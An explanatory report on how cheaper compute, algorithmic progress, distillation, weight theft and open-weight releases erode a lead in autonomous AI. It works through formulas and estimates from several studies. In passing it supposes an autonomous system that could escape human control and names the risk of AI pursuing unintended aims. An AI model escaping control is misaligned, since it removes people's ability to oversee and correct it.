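# How Algorithmic Progress and Open-Weight Releases Erode a Head Start in Autonomous AI

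## What a latency advantage is and how it can shrink

A latency advantage is how much sooner one actor could use a capability than its rivals could, whether or not it ever does. In artificial intelligence, the idea applies mostly to autonomous systems, which pursue long, many-step tasks in the world without a person directing each step. A government or company may think such systems too dangerous to use and still be unwilling to let anyone else have them first. Holding back seems safe while the lead is large, but cheaper training, better methods and published models may all shrink it.

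Suppose a state uses capable AI tools for bounded jobs. They answer research questions, check code and flag odd network traffic, and a person decides what happens next. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes roughly this kind of tool, a "Scientist AI" that would speed up research and double-check other AI systems without being an agent itself. The same state also keeps a finished autonomous system switched off in a secure data center. The state's planners see no hurry to turn it on, because they expect to notice if a rival starts building something similar and to switch theirs on first.

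Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* is a close public analogue. The American developer gave firms that maintain critical software, including Apple and Cisco, early access to its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, so that defenders would have a head start. The analogy is only partial because Anthropic deployed the model with chosen partners, while the planners in the example deploy nothing.

The terms "latency" and "hedging" come from the study of nuclear weapons. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, call a state latent if it can enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium but has not used that ability to acquire a bomb. Of the 32 states that have had the ability, 10 went on to obtain weapons. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, uses "nuclear hedging" for the strategy of keeping the option open, which falls between pursuing a weapon and giving up the program.

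Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) apply the term "latency" to AI in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, but could keep the people, data and computers to produce a good-enough substitute quickly if a crisis cut off its access to them.

### The subtraction

Political scientists mostly treat latency as a condition that a state is in or not in. To see whether an advantage is wearing away, it helps to treat it as a length of time. Latency is then the time an actor would need, from a decision to go ahead, to field a capability it does not now field. A shorter latency is better for its holder. A hedger is an actor that keeps its latency for autonomous AI short but does not field such systems. The head start is a difference between two latencies, for the same capability at the same date:

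head start = rival's latency − hedger's latency

Some invented numbers, in months, show how this can behave.

| Situation | Rival's latency | Hedger's latency | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the outset | 24 | 6 | 18 |
| Both latencies fall to a third | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the rival's latency falls | 8 | 6 | 2 |

In the second row, the hedger is still four times as fast as its rival, and in one sense it is better off than before because it could now act within two months. But its head start has dropped from 18 months to 6. Multiplying both latencies by the same factor also multiplies the difference between them by that factor, so progress that everybody shares equally can remove most of the head start.

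The third row is worse for the hedger, and it is plausible. A hedger with a finished system may need its six months for safety tests, installation and legal approval, none of which gets much faster when training gets cheaper. Approval can cause a real delay. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, became unavailable for a time, and access returned for a set of US organizations after the government gave its approval and lifted export controls.

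Latency also doesn't account for whether the hedger notices the rival's decision, which the planners in the example assumed they would. The rival starts when it decides to, but the hedger starts only after it has learned of that decision and made its own. The hedger therefore fields its system first only if noticing and deciding together take less time than its head start, which is 18 months in the first row, 6 in the second, and 2 in the third.

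Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a condition of the same form for two countries that have agreed to pause AI development. If one cheats, the other stays ahead only if detecting the cheating and restarting development take less time than the cheater needs to catch up. Ward-Jackson and McBride want European governments to agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis, because otherwise they expect decision-making to be paralyzed when speed matters most.

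### What a rival has to do, and what it can skip

How long a rival needs to catch up depends on how developers make AI models. A modern model is a large network of simple processing units, and its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between them. These strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages.

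The first big stage is pretraining. Developers run an enormous quantity of text, images and other material through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then makes the model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Post-training takes less computing than pretraining but much more labor. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. To make an agent, developers add scaffolding, ordinary software that lets the model plan, use tools and act on a computer.

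Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A rival that starts with nothing has to obtain chips, build a data center, pretrain, post-train, add scaffolding and test. Its latency is roughly the total time these steps take, less any time saved by doing some of them in parallel. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) uses construction times to decide how much notice a state should give before it leaves a treaty that caps training compute. The worrying case is a state outside the treaty that has just acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build the data center. The quickest construction of a frontier data center so far took around 4 months, and the quickest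 planned build at gigawatt scale would take 12 months. Finke therefore recommends 4 months' notice, but acknowledges that construction may get faster.

A rival can shorten the list in several ways, which cut different steps. Cheaper computing lowers the cost of training. According to Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, the computation that a dollar of AI hardware buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let developers reach a given capability with less computation, lowers the cost further. Together, they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. A limit on computing does not stop algorithmic progress, so Finke expects models to keep improving under a treaty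 cap.

Both of these still leave the rival with a model to train, whereas released weights give it one that is already trained. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify; outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, or not at all. A rival that downloads a strong open-weight model skips pretraining and much of post-training, but it still has to adapt the model, build scaffolding, test it and find enough chips to run it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) stresses that a release is irreversible, since the developer gives up any later control over who uses the model and how. The European plan above depends on this shortcut. Ward-Jackson and McBride want a permanent public laboratory that practices adapting and distilling open-weight models, so a weaker state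 would acquire latency through methods that would also cause a hedger to lose its head start.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples, and they note that it can also spread the abilities of closed models. Because distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, by itself it can bring a rival close to the frontier but no further. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, credits Chinese laboratories with real talent but attributes much of their closeness to the frontier to large-scale distillation of American models and to loopholes in export controls on chips. Anthropic has a stake in that explanation because it sells such models and wants tighter controls.

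Theft can also shrink a latency advantage. Pilz and colleagues expect rival firms, states and perhaps major terrorist groups to try to steal the weights of the most capable models. Methods can also spread without the theft of weights, through leaks or employees who change companies. A rival that stole the hedger's finished system would get most of the hedger's work at once, and the two latencies for that system might end up nearly equal.

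A hedger has some protection that an ordinary developer lacks, because outsiders cannot download a system its owner never releases and cannot easily distill one they cannot query. This is an inference from how downloading and distillation work, and it applies only to the hedger's own system. A rival could still steal that system, or use a model of similar strength that a third developer publishes or sells access to.

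### One capability, or a reserve that keeps moving

Disagreements about whether leads in AI last often confuse how long it will take for a particular capability to become available to rivals with how long a hedger can stay ahead if it renews its reserve with every generation of models.

A developer's head start in a particular capability runs out, but its head start in the best available system can persist, at least under the assumptions of an example from Pilz and colleagues. In it, three actors have large, middling and small training budgets that never change. As training becomes more efficient, the largest spender reaches some "Capability X" first, followed by the middling one and eventually an individual (the access effect). The largest spender also benefits from the greater efficiency (the performance effect), so it may already have a more dangerous capability Y when the second actor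 reaches X. Heim and Pilz call the interval before X spreads a "critical period" and expect it usually to be short.

A developer can renew its head start with newer models, as Anthropic did with its Mythos series. It gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, then also restricted Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to small groups of vetted organizations. A rival that matches Mythos Preview has not necessarily matched the later models.

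Gan models this contrast mathematically. Let *G* be the gap in capability between a leader and a follower. Each month the follower advances by *a* through its own research and closes a share *δ* of the gap by picking up what the leader has already worked out. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the rate *a* + *δG* and reaches zero in finite time. If the leader keeps moving at a steady speed *v*, the gap tends toward (*v* − *a*)/*δ*, and the follower never overtakes as long as *v* is at least *a*. To stay ahead, the leader only has to match the speed the follower would manage alone, because the follower has less to pick up as it draws near.

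That is good news for a hedger that keeps developing. But a leader can develop fast enough to stay in first place and still see the gap narrow, which reduces how long it could pause without losing first place. Even a constant gap offers less safety than it seems to. In Gan's illustrative scenario, both countries pause, so the capability gap is frozen, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that started cheating when the pause began would need 12 months to catch up. If it started a year later, it would need 8.61 months, and after two years, 5.74. As in the second row of the table, the gap stays the same but takes less time to close. These figures rest on assumed inputs and are not forecasts.

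Published figures for "the lead" usually measure how far apart two developers' models are, so they need some translation before they can be read as head starts. Anthropic thinks that tighter policy could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a leading company that is 2 to 9 months ahead. A head start is the difference between how soon each side could have an autonomous system at work, which also depends on chips, testing, permission and what the rival can download.

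### What the hedger has to be right about

The planners can be confident only if their head start stays longer, year after year, than the time they need to notice a rival and decide what to do. Having the better system today is not enough. They also need to know something about the rival's latency, as well as their own, and the rival has good reason to hide it.

They also have to keep renewing the reserve. Each generation costs money and creates a new set of weights to protect. It is unclear how well a developer can understand an autonomous system that it runs only in tests, and a rival that deploys its systems earlier may learn things the hedger does not. The bounded tools have to be good enough that the hedger can bear the losses from holding back, and no third party can be allowed to give the rival the missing pieces.

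Finally, a lead of some months is valuable only if the leader can do something useful with the time. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks people who favor racing what good it does to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do) before a rival and then stand by while the rival catches up. The question is at least as hard for a hedger, who plans to stand by. One possible answer comes from Greenblatt, who would have a leading company use its lead to work against misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders use their stronger models to build defenses before weaker actors gain the same capabilities. In either case, the work has to be finished before the rival catches up and remain useful afterward.

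## What theory predicts when training gets cheaper

A leader that wants to finish its work before a rival catches up needs some idea of how long it has. Falling training costs help the leader as well as the rival, so they may not shorten that time. Two groups of researchers have built simple mathematical models of this, and their conclusions appear to conflict. The biggest spenders stay ahead in one model but eventually lose nearly all of their advantage in the other.

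### One improvement, two effects

Pilz and colleagues start with a developer who invests *i* dollars in training. The hardware available at the time determines how many operations that money buys, *b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*), and the available algorithms determine the performance those operations produce, *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*). Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word. A capability is a real-world problem that the model can solve, such as writing working code, and it appears once performance passes some level.

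Both functions improve with time, so on a graph of performance against investment, the curve moves up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect, and the upward shift is the performance effect. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. OpenAI could also use cheaper methods, and it reportedly spent up to $100 million on GPT-4.

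The earlier example, in which the largest of three spenders reaches every capability first, assumes that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone gets improvements at the same time, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. These simplifying assumptions nearly guarantee the result, since everyone is on the same curve and one actor has more money.

Pilz and colleagues then relax the assumptions. Investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders, and leading developers now publish much less about their methods. Both changes widen the gap, while published weights narrow it.

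### How long until a smaller budget is enough

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, but one more assumption turns the access effect into a date. Suppose a training run costs *C* today and the cost of matching it falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years it costs *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup>. An actor with a budget of *B* can afford it when *C*/*g*<sup>*t*</sup> = *B*, and taking natural logarithms gives

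*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

The factor *g* is the yearly gain from algorithms multiplied by the yearly gain from hardware. For a run that costs $100 million today, the waiting times are roughly these:

| Rival's budget | Algorithms 3×, hardware 1.4× (*g* = 4.2) | Algorithms 6×, hardware 1.4× (*g* = 8.4) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 19 months | 13 months |
| $1 million | 39 months | 26 months |

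These inputs are illustrative. The 3 is a common estimate for the first stage of training, and the 6 represents faster estimates. Because of the logarithm, cutting a rival's budget by another factor of ten adds only 19 months to its wait in the slower case, and doubling the yearly gain from algorithms shortens the wait by only about a third.

The hardware figure holds up fairly well. It matches the two-year doubling mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, puts at 2.07 years for machine-learning chips. Del Sozzo et al. (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's top chips grew by 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025 and their launch prices by 22.7%. That implies speed per dollar grew by about 37% a year. For chips bought between 2023 and 2025, Epoch AI puts the gain higher, at 49% a year, with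 a plausible range of 36% to 66%. The exact figure hardly matters, since using 49% shortens the 19 months only to about 18.

It matters more that these are purchase prices, because a small actor will probably rent its chips, and rents have recently gone up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that the rental price of Nvidia's H100 chip had risen by 40%. The spot rental price of the newer B200 rose by 28% between May and November 2026, according to the Chinese news site TMTPost (2026). If hardware brought a renter no savings, *g* would be 3 and the wait for the $10 million budget would be about 25 months.

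The formula gives the date when a rival can afford the final training run. It leaves out the cost of failed experiments, salaries and running the model afterward. That last cost is falling too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

The waiting time is one part of a rival's latency. Suppose a rival with a fixed budget of $10 million needs six months of work once it can afford the run, and a hedger can field its own finished system in four months. With *g* at 4.2, the rival must wait 19 months, so its latency today is 19 + 6 = 25 months and the head start is 25 − 4 = 21 months. A year later, the rival has 7 months left to wait and the head start is 9 months. After 19 months, the rival can afford the run and the head start is 2 months. Over that period, the head start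 shrinks by one month every month, even if the rival does nothing but wait.

### Do small developers nearly catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leader's advantage in performance shrinks as well. Their mechanism is diminishing returns. They measure a model by its loss, a number that is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Loss falls with training compute *C* according to an empirical rule:

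*L*(*C*) = *A* *C*<sup>−*α*</sup> + *L*<sub>0</sub>, with *A* = 1070, *α* = 0.155 and *L*<sub>0</sub> = 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below *L*<sub>0</sub>. Each doubling of compute removes about 10% of the remaining loss above *L*<sub>0</sub>, so each doubling removes less than the one before.

Now let two developers start with $1,000 each. One (the "meek" developer) keeps spending $1,000 per model, while the leader multiplies its spending by *s* = 3.57 every year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times), so their shared gain is *g* = 3.92. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is the compute they start with, the gap in loss after *t* years is

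Δ*L* = *A*(*g*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*α*</sup> − *A*((*gs*)<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*α*</sup>

Both terms shrink toward zero, the leader's faster. The gap therefore opens at first and then closes. It is widest when

*t* = ln[ln(*gs*) / ln(*g*)] / (*α* ln *s*)

which is about 3.3 years with these numbers. An older estimate of *α* puts the turning point at about 10 years. The table follows the two developers over time. Its last column is the number of years since the leader had the compute, adjusted for better algorithms, that the meek developer has now.

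| Years since the start | Leader's spending per model | Gap in loss | Meek developer's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 |

The gap in loss peaks and then falls, but the lag in years never stops growing. This follows from putting Gundlach and colleagues' growth rates into their formula, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. The growing lag matters to a hedger because a head start is a length of time. If the convergence model is right, being years ahead may eventually make little difference to how well a model predicts text, but that doesn't show that the newest capabilities will reach small developers any sooner.

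The evidence for convergence is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best models at any price with the best that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) to run. On a broad test of knowledge, the cheap models caught up quickly. But when they grouped models by size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or seemed to widen. Their data therefore support convergence better for the cost of running a model than for training one.

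### When a small difference in error is a large difference in ability

Loss may be the wrong thing to measure, as Gundlach and colleagues partly concede. Very little human text consists of elementary arithmetic, but a model has to learn the rules of arithmetic to predict that text reliably. Learning them barely lowers the average loss but gives the model a new ability. Gundlach and colleagues are also unsure whether their theoretical model applies to reinforcement learning or to training on AI-generated data, where a model can learn things that are not in human text. This is a serious gap because so much of the improvement in AI now comes from post-training.

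A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), works out which measures converge when two developers' compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. Any smooth measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, will converge because both developers approach the limit. Under a technical condition on the shape of the curve, a measure without a limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, converges only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

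The two kinds of measure can describe the same models. Suppose a task has *n* steps, and the model fails each step independently with probability *ε*. It completes the whole task half the time when

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *ε*)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets it handle tasks ten times as long. A hedger should care about this case most, because autonomous AI consists of long tasks with many steps. The formula assumes that one mistake ruins the task, so an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes would do better.

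Small gains in reliability can also require much more training compute. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much. With *g* at 4.2, a developer on a fixed budget would wait a little over three years for each halving.

Both sides can be right, as in chess. A program on a cheap phone can beat the human world champion, so small programs have caught up for anyone who only wants to beat people, but they still lose to stronger programs.

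### Leaders may spend what they save

The leader's spending has so far been an assumption, but Epoch AI has argued that efficiency gains themselves increase it. It reasoned that better methods make a very large training run more rewarding, and that cheaper AI can replace more human labor, so customers buy more of it. Epoch AI was responding to the reaction to V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that matched or beat one of Meta's largest models with about a tenth of the training compute. Many commentators concluded from V3 that AI companies would need fewer chips, while Epoch AI expected them to need more.

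Epoch AI points out that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. That rules out the idea that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the increase. Efficiency could still reduce spending once the market is saturated. Computing became vastly cheaper after 1945, and the share of the American economy spent on computers grew to about 1% by 2000, then fell as the market became saturated. If AI stopped at the level of a good chatbot, Epoch AI would expect efficiency to cut spending on AI too.

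There is little sign of that yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The share of the world's AI compute owned by the five largest cloud companies also rose, from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

The access-time formula can also account for rising spending. If the leader's next model costs three times as much as its last, a rival on a fixed budget has to wait about nine months longer for it (ln(3)/ln(4.2) years). The $10 million rival that waits 19 months for this year's $100 million model would wait 28 months for a $300 million model released next year, but the older capability would still spread as fast as before.

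How much of a head start survives also depends on the type of efficiency gain. Epoch AI expects most of V3's new methods to keep working in the largest training runs, so leaders can use them to get further ahead. Distillation mostly helps followers reproduce what already exists. A hedger would therefore lose more of its head start to a year of better distillation than to a year of better methods for large-scale training, even if both cut costs equally.

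### A threshold or a contest

Which effect matters more to a hedger depends on what it is afraid of.

Some harms need only a fixed level of capability. Fogelson and colleagues give the examples of a model that can reliably help someone reproduce a software vulnerability, or guide a novice through key steps toward a biological weapon. Once a rival's model can do this, the harm is possible, and it makes little difference that the leader's model is much better. The access effect therefore determines when such harms become possible. Pilz and colleagues apply it to a developer much like the hedger, which correctly judges a model to be uncontrollable and declines to deploy it. Efficiency gains would still spread the ability to build such a model, and quite possibly someone would build one. The benefit of the leader's restraint is the time before others can build the model, and whatever anyone manages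 to do in that time.

In other cases the outcome depends on whose system is stronger. Pilz and colleagues mention financial trading and lawsuits, where a slight edge can win most of the prize. The performance effect matters most in these cases. Even if performance levels off, the leader keeps an advantage because it owns more chips and can run more copies of its model. But the stronger system does not always win. A very good protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

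The planners in the earlier example face both problems. If they keep their autonomous system switched off because they think any such system could escape human control, the danger arrives when the first careless rival crosses the threshold. Their superior system doesn't prevent that, and switching it on might add a second danger. If they mainly fear losing a military or economic struggle, their lead in performance is worth much more, but only once the system is running. Until then, their bounded tools have to hold off the rival.

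The distinction also affects what a hedger can expect from export controls. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting a rival's chips can preserve a lasting gap where unlimited performance matters. For a capability with a fixed threshold, the same controls only delay the rival, as long as its hardware and algorithms keep improving at a steady rate.

### Whether a hedger can pay for its lead

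In the optimistic half of the theory, the leader spends more every year. Fogelson and colleagues note that this can last only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it, and much of that revenue comes from deployment. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $25 billion about a quarter later, which SemiAnalysis links to rapidly growing demand for a new Claude model and for Claude Code, its coding agent. A hedger that refuses to field autonomous systems gives up sales of this kind and has to find the money elsewhere, such as by selling bounded tools or, if it is a state, through taxes.

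Suppose a hedger starts by spending ten times as much as its rival, and the rival triples its spending every year. If the hedger's budget stays flat, the rival catches up in about 25 months. If the hedger doubles its budget every year, catching up takes about five years and eight months. Shared improvements in hardware and algorithms don't change these figures. Once the rival is ahead, a hedger with a flat budget becomes the meek developer in the convergence model, and its rival becomes the leader.

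The value of experience is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of the coding-agent work that OpenAI's researchers use was doubling roughly every month in October 2026. Pilz and colleagues say that capable models might speed up research on chips and algorithms, which would give the developer that uses them a higher *g* than everyone else. A hedger could get some of that benefit by letting agents work only inside its own laboratory, but it would no longer be holding back completely, and it would have to trust the agents with the research that produces their successors.

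A hedger that sells little and publishes nothing can keep more of its improvements to itself, which lowers its rivals' *g*. Fogelson and colleagues think this secrecy could slow followers substantially, but not stop them permanently unless shared progress stopped entirely. Neither model includes a leader that keeps developing systems it never deploys, so neither shows whether secrecy would make up for the lost revenue and experience.

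## Measured rates of algorithmic progress

How long a rival must wait for an affordable training run depends on how fast methods improve. Researchers' estimates of that rate range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year. A ten-thousandfold fall in the compute required would take more than eight years at 3× a year and a little over two at 60×. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that limits on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

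Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. Some compare released models, while others train small models with old and new methods and compare the results.

### Estimates from existing models

The most widely used figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They took 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (*N*), the amount of text it learned from (*D*) and its date (*t*). In simplified form:

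*L* = *E* + *A*/(*N*e<sup>*at*</sup>)<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/(*D*e<sup>*bt*</sup>)<sup>*β*</sup>

*E* is the loss that no model can go below. The rates *a* and *b* describe how quickly better methods increase the benefit of each parameter and each piece of training text, so a later model performs as if it were larger and trained on more text than it was. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the fit implies that the compute required for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Required compute therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

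The formula treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. But some have better methods, and if those developers also train larger models, the fit can't cleanly separate skill from size. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the study, cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. The 2024 study also covers only pretraining, and only up to 2023.

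Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extended the measurement to newer models. Their first problem was that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, wear out quickly. An easy test can't separate two strong models and a hard one can't separate two weak ones. They therefore put models and tests on one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

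score = *σ*(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

where *C*<sub>*m*</sub> is the model's capability, *D*<sub>*b*</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty, *α*<sub>*b*</sub> sets how sharply scores rise, and *σ* is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took overlapping sets of tests, the fit can compare models that never took the same one. On this scale the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

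The second step brings in training compute, *F*:

*C*<sub>*m*</sub> = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. To find *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but used the same methods and data. They had enough information for three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models, which gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year (e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>).

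The least reliable input is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a rate of 4× a year, while using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×. Across the three families, the confidence intervals range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. When Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from every model with a compute figure, the rate fell to 2.7×, though they expect this estimate to be too low because it attributes gains from better methods to compute.

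They also checked the result without any formula for compute, by looking for later models that reached a similar capability with less of it. The yearly reductions ranged from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. Such comparisons can be very misleading. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. xAI probably used its compute less efficiently, since attributing the difference to a month of ordinary progress would imply a yearly reduction of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million×.

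### Measuring catch-up directly

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, argues that this direct comparison deserves more weight. Scher distinguishes how far improved methods will advance the best models from how soon someone can match an existing capability with less compute. The access effect depends on the second, which Scher calls catch-up.

For each of several score levels on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher identified the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median rate across levels was 16× a year, and a weighted average was 57×. Rates at individual levels ranged from 2× to about 30,000×, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. Dropping Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose training the commenter suspected had wasted compute, lowered the average to 44× and left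 the median at 16×. After weighing these results against earlier work, Scher estimates a rate of about 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

A comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba makes a high rate plausible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. If that pace continued, the training compute needed for a given performance would fall around 40× a year. But the newer model writes long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Scher notes that it costs more to run. This offsets some of the compute saved in training, so a rival that can train such a model with less compute still needs chips to run it.

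Scher also counts savings from distillation, which makes sense for a capability that others can buy or download. The catch-up rate is probably too high for a system that a hedger keeps secret, because rivals can't distill it. Neither Scher nor Ho and colleagues discuss that case.

Estimates from 2026 leave the rate uncertain. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI article is 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the smallest training run that scored 15% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The compute required fell 50-fold over the period studied, or 8,000-fold when the data included small developers. Small developers clearly matter to the spread of models trained with little compute, although 15% is a very low bar, since random guessing earns about 10%.

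*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found much less movement. It used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones with errors below 2%. In mathematics, the limit kept rising. These results are hard to reconcile with a single rate of progress for every skill, so a hedger worried about one capability can't assume that the average rate applies to it.

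### Retraining with the old methods

Fast annual rates of algorithmic progress compound into very large gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the newer model's methods should be nearly a million times as efficient. Epoch AI finds this suspicious because the two designs do not look that different. Experiments can test whether the innovations between an old model and a new one account for the claimed gain.

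*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate, derived from the 2024 study, that methods had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers started with a small transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It had 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by modern standards. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

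Most of the components gave a gain of less than 2×. Multiplying the individual gains, including the one from switching to transformers from the older design, predicted a total of 21.7×, but a direct comparison gave 7.9×. Adding generous figures from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text, and mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each word) brought the total to about 76×, which left most of the 22,000× unexplained.

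Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether the gains grow with the size of the training run. They trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to about 20 million. The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was the leading design before the transformer and reads text one piece at a time. For runs of at least 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the losses followed these rules:

- Transformer: *L* − 1.9 = 86.2 *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>
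- LSTM: *L* − 1.9 = 39.7 *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>

Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's compute saving grows as *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, where *C* is the compute the LSTM needs, so each tenfold increase in *C* roughly doubles the saving. The saving was 7.9× at a modest level of performance and 29× at a better one.

At 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, the fitted lines imply that replacing LSTMs with early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data contributes another 3.7×, and everything else contributes 2.6×. The combined gain is about 3,360×, roughly a factor of 6.5 below the earlier estimate of 22,000×. The move from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. Over eleven years, 3,360× averages about 2.1×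 a year, compared with 2.5× a year for the earlier estimate.

At the small scale of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of perhaps 20× over the whole period, less than the 32× they attribute to a decade of better hardware.

The large-scale total depends on extrapolating the LSTM line about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the curves fixed at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Developers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might have done better. The finding that savings grow with scale is better supported than any particular total.

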